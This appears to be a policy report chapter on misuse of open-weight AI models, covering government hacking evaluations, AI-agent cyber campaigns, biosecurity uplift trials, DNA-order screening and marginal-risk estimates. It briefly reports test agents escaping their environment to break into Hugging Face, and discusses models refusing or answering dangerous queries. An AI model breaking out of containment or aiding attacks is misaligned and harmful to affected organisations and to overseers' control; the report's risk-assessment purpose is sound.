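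The judge in the Wisconsin case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images because American constitutional law protects some private possession at home. The ruling did not extend that protection to production. It therefore does little to protect someone who generated the images, but it may protect a person who only received them, provided no real child appears in them.

A possession offence is most useful once police have the computer, although encryption can still prevent them from reading the evidence. If the owner has deleted the images but kept an add-on trained on a known victim, the add-on alone could support a charge under the UK law. The offence would also give websites a clearer reason to remove such files and block exact copies of known ones.

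Realistic fakes also complicate other prosecutions. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of abuse came from an AI model. In the UK, this claim doesn't help against a charge of possessing the images, because the law treats realistic fakes like photographs. It can help a great deal against a charge of committing the abuse, because prosecutors then have to prove that a real child was abused.

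## Cyberattacks with downloaded models

Hacking groups already use open-weight models to break into networks. Investigators know more about these attacks than about fraud with local models because the attackers' software can leave behind commands and sometimes whole transcripts. In government tests, the best open-weight models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But those models need a server, and a model that fits on consumer hardware did much worse when tested.

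### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models.

The first part of the comparison consists of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched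 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result for the highest level is the least certain because that level has only eight tasks.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in flaws. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models for hacking.

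Together, these results give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given six to ten months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

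The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), similarly found GLM-5.2 comparable in hacking to Opus 4.6 and overall to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed those models by about four months in hacking and six months in general ability.

Refusals hardly affected AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, usually one that involved taking a program apart, and AISI tried again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI had seen GLM-5.2 refuse most openly malicious requests, so SaferAI's tasks may have been worded more neutrally. SaferAI also places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in hacking, but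 it can't have had a full set of scores for that comparison.

### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer or read its data. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its July results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

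Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later. It had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and that this was higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that GLM-5.3 scored lower than both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

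Anthropic then ran ExploitBench itself. The benchmark uses flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance, so on this benchmark an open-weight model did repeat the April jump. Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is about as quick as AISI's figure for the lag would suggest.

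In a second Anthropic benchmark, the model must take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison with Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 could do something that its predecessor from June could not.

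Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. But Fasano and colleagues, who ran the tests, acknowledge that the model can help defenders, and they cite a separate assessment in which CAISI calls it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Other open-weight models were much weaker. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. CAISI still gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's, apparently because the benchmark gives credit for milestones towards a full exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about five per 41. The testers may have used different tools and token limits, but the newest closed models were probably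 still well ahead of GLM-5.3.

### Which of these models run at home

The models with the best results are far too large for a gaming card:

| Model | Memory needed | Hacking result | Fits in 128 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 377 GB at 4 bits | 50 exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 377 GB at 4 bits | Level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks | No |
| Kimi K3 | About 1,400 GB at 4 bits | Ran no code of its own on 41 ExploitBench tasks | No |
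| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81 GB at about 2 bits | No full exploit in any simulated break-in | Yes |

*deepseek v4 thinks different* compared models on simulated break-ins with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens. It describes V4 Flash as a capable autonomous model, but one that failed to complete an exploit in any scenario. An older DeepSeek model, V3.2, had made no real progress. The version of V4 Flash that fits on a laptop is heavily compressed, so it would probably do no better than the full model.

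In the same comparison, V4-Pro added little on its own but a good deal in combination with Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Most benchmarks test one model at a time, so they may underestimate an attacker who uses several. Using two models at home takes more memory, unless the user loads them in turn.

AISI, CAISI and Anthropic focused on the largest models, so the hacking ability of models that run on a gaming card has to be estimated. Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on a general index, but the index doesn't measure how well a model breaks into a network. Small models have taken roughly two to nine months to catch up with large open-weight ones. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August 2026, so a model with similar hacking skills might run on a gaming card sometime between late October 2026 and late May 2027.

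That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through practice on hacking tasks, and another developer could train a small model the same way. But an attack takes many steps, and performance drops more for small models than for large ones when each step depends on the previous one.

### How long an attack takes on one machine

AISI's 100-million-token runs help show how much the speed of home hardware limits an attacker. Suppose a home machine writes 30 tokens per second and has to write all 100 million itself:

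100,000,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

This is an upper bound, because an agent reads far more than it writes. At each step, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including the results of earlier commands, and the model replies with a short new command. Sending the model a 50,000-token conversation 2,000 times already adds up to 100 million tokens.

A computer running a language model processes input much faster than it generates output. It has to read the weights from memory again for each token it generates. The whole input is available from the start, so the computer can read each layer's weights once and apply them to hundreds of input tokens together. It can also reuse stored results and process only the text added since the last step.

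AISI's costs suggest that the model writes only a small share of the tokens in a run. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. Anthropic's list prices for these models, per million tokens, were $25 for output, $5 for new input and $0.50 for input stored from an earlier step. Even if all the input had been billed at the lowest price, $85 would have paid for only about 1.4 million output tokens (1.4 × $25 + 98.6 × $0.50 ≈ $84).

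At 30 tokens per second, writing 1.4 million tokens takes 13 hours. A home machine could finish such a run in about a day if its model wrote no more than Opus and it had room for the whole conversation. Small models often write more before they act, and laptops slow down as conversations grow, so several days may be more realistic. An attacker could wait that long. The greater obstacle is that the models that fit on the machine are not yet good enough.

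An attacker who rents a server is no longer limited by the speed of consumer hardware. Unsloth measured 3,050 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B with 64 simultaneous users. At that rate, generating 100 million output tokens would take about nine hours.

Hosted open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, few attackers would buy a powerful home computer to save money. Those who run models at home probably want to avoid leaving payment records or sending their requests to a company.

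### Attacks observed in 2026

In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

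The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives the model a command line, divides an intrusion into tasks and keeps a shared record of what the agents find. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese.

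Reports differ on how many attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike infers with only moderate confidence.

The agents mainly added speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file of login keys, which the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to read officials' mailboxes, as a skilled person could have done. According to CrowdStrike's report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*,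 the agents probably let one operator try more techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand.

The campaign does not show that hackers need downloaded models. ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. The press accounts name DeepSeek's model but not the computer it ran on. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the public release of the weights made no difference.

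Vapor Panda is unlikely to have used a home computer. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Averaged over all 11 days, that is almost 1,500 tokens per second. Reusing stored results would reduce the computation, but the group was attacking many organisations at once.

The Russian security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and waited two weeks before bringing in an AI agent. The agent secured its access to the first machine within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. It took three to four days to gain control of the administrator accounts. Help Net Security writes that the language model ran on the attackers' own control server. If so, this would be the clearest case of a self-hosted model, but the article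 doesn't name the model, and it may be that only the software that called it ran on that server.

Other investigators found logs and scripts from several groups. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that groups linked to the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the groups may also have grown in other ways. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's domains.

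TeamT5's researchers think the hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and rarely refuses requests. They had seen no attacks using the more capable Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. So far, price seems to have mattered more to the hackers than using the strongest model available.

The same investigations also found hackers using hosted American models. A company that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT to help decrypt messages stolen from a think tank employee. Another group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move through a Taiwanese company's network. DeepSeek's lax safeguards save hackers effort, but strict safeguards have not stopped them from using other services.

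These attacks are becoming more common. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and had observed 126 in October by the time it published its report, although some of the rise may come from better detection. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs use the program too, but have found no evidence of hacking that runs entirely without a human.

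### Malware that calls a model

With most AI-assisted malware, the model stays on the attacker's side. In Kaspersky's case, the program on the victim's computer contained no AI and only carried out commands. This is more practical because a useful model takes up several gigabytes and would run slowly on an ordinary office computer.

In August 2025, the security company ESET discovered PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It sent requests through Ollama to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which wrote new scripts for finding, copying and encrypting files each time. Criminals could use the same technique to make malware harder to recognise by its code.

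Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported a real attack a month earlier. The malware, LameHug, used a Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents from infected computers. Qwen is an open-weight model, but LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access.

### Home servers as targets

People who run models at home can also become victims. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners who want to use the model from another device can change that setting, but if their router also lets in outside traffic, strangers can use the model too, because Ollama does not require a password by default.

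The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such machines for 293 days and published the results in January 2026. They found about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, in homes and data centres. Fewer were open at any one time, because the total covers the whole period and home internet addresses often change. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings.

An attacker who finds an open host gets free computing power. Any record of the requests is on the owner's machine, and the traffic comes from the owner's address. Criminals already steal access to company models in a similar way. CrowdStrike (2026) describes one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in its first two minutes. A typical home machine would be little use for that much traffic, but it could write phishing messages for weeks before its owner noticed the noise or a higher electricity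 bill.

Almost half the hosts that SentinelOne and Censys found offered tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running a command or searching files. The danger is usually limited because Ollama passes the model's request to another program, which can run or reject it. The owner's files are at risk mainly if strangers can also reach that program or if Ollama has a flaw.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz found one such flaw in Ollama. A malicious model download could make Ollama overwrite other files on the computer, which could let an attacker run programs there. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw within days, but the fix protected only people who installed the new version. Owners can avoid most of these risks by updating the software and making sure it can't be reached from the internet.

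### Whether open weights help defenders

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. The main example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an exploit benchmark, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

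An open-weight model has two advantages in such an emergency. A company can run it on its own servers, so the company doesn't have to send anyone the records of the break-in, which often contain passwords and customer data. The model is also less likely to refuse. A hosted model that refuses hacking tasks as consistently as Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's test may also refuse to help a victim understand the attack.

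But most victims don't have Hugging Face's AI specialists or its access to plenty of servers. Selected defenders can also get strong closed models with fewer restrictions. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Open weights matter most to defenders who can't join such programmes.

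SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot change its defences that fast. CrowdStrike's data from the first half of 2026 support his point about attackers' speed. Of the attacks it saw on flaws for which someone had published exploit code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's publication. An organisation that updates its software once a month will therefore often be too late, although the 88% is a share of those attacks and not of all flaws.

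Attackers can also use AI to write exploits instead of waiting for someone else to publish the code. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and it combined the two into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Tom's Hardware estimates that the price corresponds to 100 to 300 million tokens, or 3,500 to 10,000 per second over the eight hours. Few home machines could process tokens that fast, but attackers who use a hosted service can easily afford $20.

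Defenders have the advantage before software is released. A company can use an AI model to search its own source code for flaws and remove them before attackers see them. Cisco has published open-weight models, called Antares, for this kind of search. Software that updates itself, such as a browser, also gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after it becomes public.

Old systems benefit much less. After the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike advised organisations to replace login keys if they suspect a leak and to update servers that have been connected to the internet for years. Organisations can do both without AI, but they need staff and sometimes permission to interrupt a service. An open-weight model could have identified the old keys in the Greek case, but someone would still have had to replace them.

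AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A lag of four to seven months may be enough for a software company to find and fix many of the flaws in its own software, but a hospital that can't replace an old server for several years would remain exposed even if the lag doubled.

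## Biological weapons assistance from downloaded models

Someone planning a biological attack would need far less text from a model than a hacker does. A hacking agent works through an intrusion one command at a time, but in biology a few correct answers could save a person weeks of failed experiments. Slow home hardware is therefore little obstacle. However, the small models that fit on it store fewer specialist facts, and their users still have to do the laboratory work themselves. In a trial with 153 novices, access to the best models of mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number who completed that work.

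### Why speed matters less than knowledge

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 of the novices access to hosted models for eight weeks. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. A home machine generating 30 tokens per second could have produced them in about 13 hours. An old desktop PC generating five per second would have needed just over three days of running time over the eight weeks. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens for a single run of its simulated network attacks.

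Small models are limited more by their lack of knowledge. They do worse than larger models on factual questions even when the two score similarly on general indexes, and the gap may be wider for specialist laboratory methods because few documents describe them. Developers can widen it further by filtering those documents out of the training data.

Wrong answers also hinder a user more in biology than in hacking. An experiment can take days to fail without revealing which step went wrong, and a beginner may never suspect the model's advice.

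### What written tests measure

Early studies compared written plans. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes both results, which concern models that are now several generations old.

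Later models do much better on difficult questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problem-solving in specialised laboratory work. According to the same review, the top-scoring model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

A high score on this test doesn't mean a beginner could get the same help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may leave out the detail that matters, or not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do. The scientists Anthropic found using Claude for sensitive research had even more training, so results from novices are a poor guide to how much such scientists gain.

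### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

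The five tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. The researchers had expected 40.4% of participants with models and 18.8% of those without to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

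The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers did not plan this analysis before the study, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

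The benefit varied by task. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models still got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

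Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn from a video than from text. The participants with models also became less convinced over time that the models helped them. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Participants might have done better with more practice using the models.

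The work was easier in some ways than it would be in a real attack. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and they split the process into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. A person working alone would have to find a place to work, obtain supplies and avoid attracting attention.

The companies switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so the models ran without them, as local models do. The trial's models also had about the same general capability as the best models that ran on gaming cards a year later. The trial is therefore probably a better guide to models run at home in late 2026 than to the newest hosted ones, although a small model's weaker factual knowledge would probably make it less helpful than the models the participants used.

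The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of newer models by Reflection AI, an American developer. Nine of ten novices using Beam, the company's first open-weight model, scored zero, as did eight of ten using Kimi K3. These results are reassuring, but the evidence is weak. With one success in ten, the true success rate for Beam users could be as high as about 45%. Reflection AI was also testing its own product, and the trial was desk-based, with no laboratory work.

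### Which questions open-weight models answer

A separate set of tests measures whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 such questions to 52 models, ten times each. They also asked 144 harmless questions to see whether cautious models refused too much. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
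|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open, too large for a gaming card | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open, fits on a gaming card | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open, needs a server | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open, needs a server | 5.6% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most relevant to consumer hardware, but Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was correct or usable. A small model that answers 63% of dangerous questions may get many of them wrong. The figures for open-weight models also apply only to the original files, since users can remove the refusals.

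Two other tests of GLM-5.2 support this finding. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy either. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Because dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications, these tasks may have looked more innocent than the questions in *BioTIER*, a third of which GLM-5.2 refused. SaferAI also placed the model's ability in biology only a few months behind that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a gaming card.

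Reflection AI reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous *BioTIER* questions. That is a higher rate than any open-weight model had in the earlier comparison, so developers of open-weight models can raise refusal rates considerably if they try. Beam's 501 billion weights take up about 251 GB at 4 bits each, so few people will run it at home.

Someone looking for a permissive model doesn't need to try many. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and combining it with five other models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio, which developed the test, concludes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This conclusion holds only if the permissive model's answers are useful, which the test did not measure.

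Unlike downloaded copies, hosted models can change after release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, after Google added a filter, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can propose new sequences or predict how a change might affect a protein. Researchers use them to develop medicines and enzymes, and many developers publish the weights.

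The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2025 preprint in which researchers used such models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked when the researchers built them in the laboratory. Bacteriophages don't infect people, but the experiment shows that a model can help design a functioning virus.

The developers of Evo 2, one of the models used in that work, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Because the weights are public, other researchers were able to test this safeguard by fine-tuning a version with 7 billion weights on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The improvement was modest, and predicting sequences better is far from producing a working virus. But the model takes up only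 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is small enough to fit on a gaming card.

These models currently offer more to specialists than to novices, because the user has to know what property to look for, judge the proposals and test them in a laboratory. A language model could make them easier to use by choosing tools and interpreting the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that software connecting a language model to such tools can make the language model more capable than it is alone, and can lead it to give help it would otherwise refuse.

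### Whether biology favours attackers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that biology gives attackers a large advantage. In July 2026, technology companies argued in an open letter that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He said defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

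The history of those vaccines supports his view of defence. Moderna designed its vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but Americans outside clinical trials could not get a vaccine until December. Most of that time went into testing and production, and vaccinating the public took much longer. Better AI would therefore speed up vaccine design, which was already fast. Some defences, such as clean indoor air, don't depend on identifying the virus first, but installing them is slow too.

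Existing evidence gives less support to his view of attack. Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence, even though they had a laboratory and materials. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own facilities, but its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. An attacker still needs hands-on skill and equipment, which a text answer cannot provide.

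A model might still lower these obstacles for people who have some training. Many biology graduates have laboratory experience but may lack the specialist advice that a model can give. Better advice might also have corrected some of the mistakes behind Aum Shinrikyo's failure. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic considers Claude Opus 4.8 plausibly able to help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the threshold for helping experts develop new ones.

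Opus 4.8 was available by May 2026. If biological ability followed the general lag of five to twelve months for models on home hardware, a comparable model would run on a gaming card between October 2026 and May 2027. The wait will probably be longer because of the gap in factual knowledge. Amodei himself presents the attacker's advantage as a worry and wants tests before release to settle the question.

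### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from its sequence requires physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen each order against databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If they find a match, staff check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and they can refuse to fill it. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a local model or a textbook.

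Legal requirements have been patchy. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen their orders, but it did not cover privately funded purchases. In May 2025, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The UK published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. After an attack, records would help investigators trace an order even if it had passed the company's screening.

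If screening DNA orders is voluntary, customers can look for a company that doesn't do it, and companies that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid. A national law requiring screening would bind only companies under its jurisdiction. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the manufacturers would have to build checks into the machines.

Design models create another problem, because screening software looks for similarity to known threats. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that several screening programs had missed AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. They worked with the developers to update the programs before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work, though the researchers had not made the proteins to test whether any did.

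Screening DNA orders also does not prevent the misuse of dangerous organisms that laboratories already hold. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, came from a scientist at a US Army research institute, who had no need to order DNA.

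## Estimating the added risk of a release before it happens

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so it has to estimate before release how much harm they might cause. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. It depends on who would misuse the model, how well they could manage without it and how other people will modify it later. Careful assessments can find that each release in a series adds little risk, even when the releases together add a lot.

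### Six steps of an assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps and apply them to one kind of misuse at a time. They worked through two examples:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
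| 2. Existing risk without open-weight models | Free tools already search for flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites remove known images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by attackers | Models adapted to one person, which non-experts can use; real victims |
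| 5. Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the same models | Websites can restrict the adapted models, but nobody can recall the general ones |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The fourth step explains the difference, because adapted image models let people with no editing skill make sexual pictures of a chosen person, which earlier tools did not. The existing risk alone doesn't explain it, since harmful tools existed in both fields before open-weight models.

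The estimate of added risk depends on what the assessor compares the release with. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little for someone who can read the same explanation online. It may add more for someone whose only alternative is a hosted model that refuses to answer, unless they can easily get around the refusal. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want assessors to check how well a hosted model's safeguards work before treating it as the safe alternative.

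They also applied the six steps to seven earlier misuse studies and found six of the analyses incomplete. They think this partly explains the dispute over open-weight models, because researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions.

The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 had built complete browser exploits in Anthropic's tests, and hackers linked to the Chinese state were using DeepSeek models to write exploits. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it is easy to see what needs revising.

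The framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it can't settle whether to release one. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in because American hosted models declined to help. A decision about releasing GLM-5.2 would have to weigh such help against attackers' use of the model. Kapoor and colleagues add that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse.

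### Putting numbers on added harm

A simple expression combines the main quantities:

expected added harm per year = actors × chance of an attempt × change in success rate × harm per success

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people have the motive and basic skills to extort money from companies, and 1% of them try in a given year. Without the new model, 2% of attempts succeed. With it, 3% do, and each success costs the victim $5 million:

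10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $5 million = $5 million

This assumes that the release doesn't change how many people try. An easier crime will probably attract more of them. If the share who try also rises from 1% to 1.5%, the calculation has to compare all successes with and without the model:

10,000 × (0.015 × 0.03 − 0.01 × 0.02) × $5 million = $12.5 million

The added harm is two and a half times as large, although the model is no more capable than before. Capability tests help estimate the change in success rate, but not how many people want to commit the crime or how many would start because it became easier.

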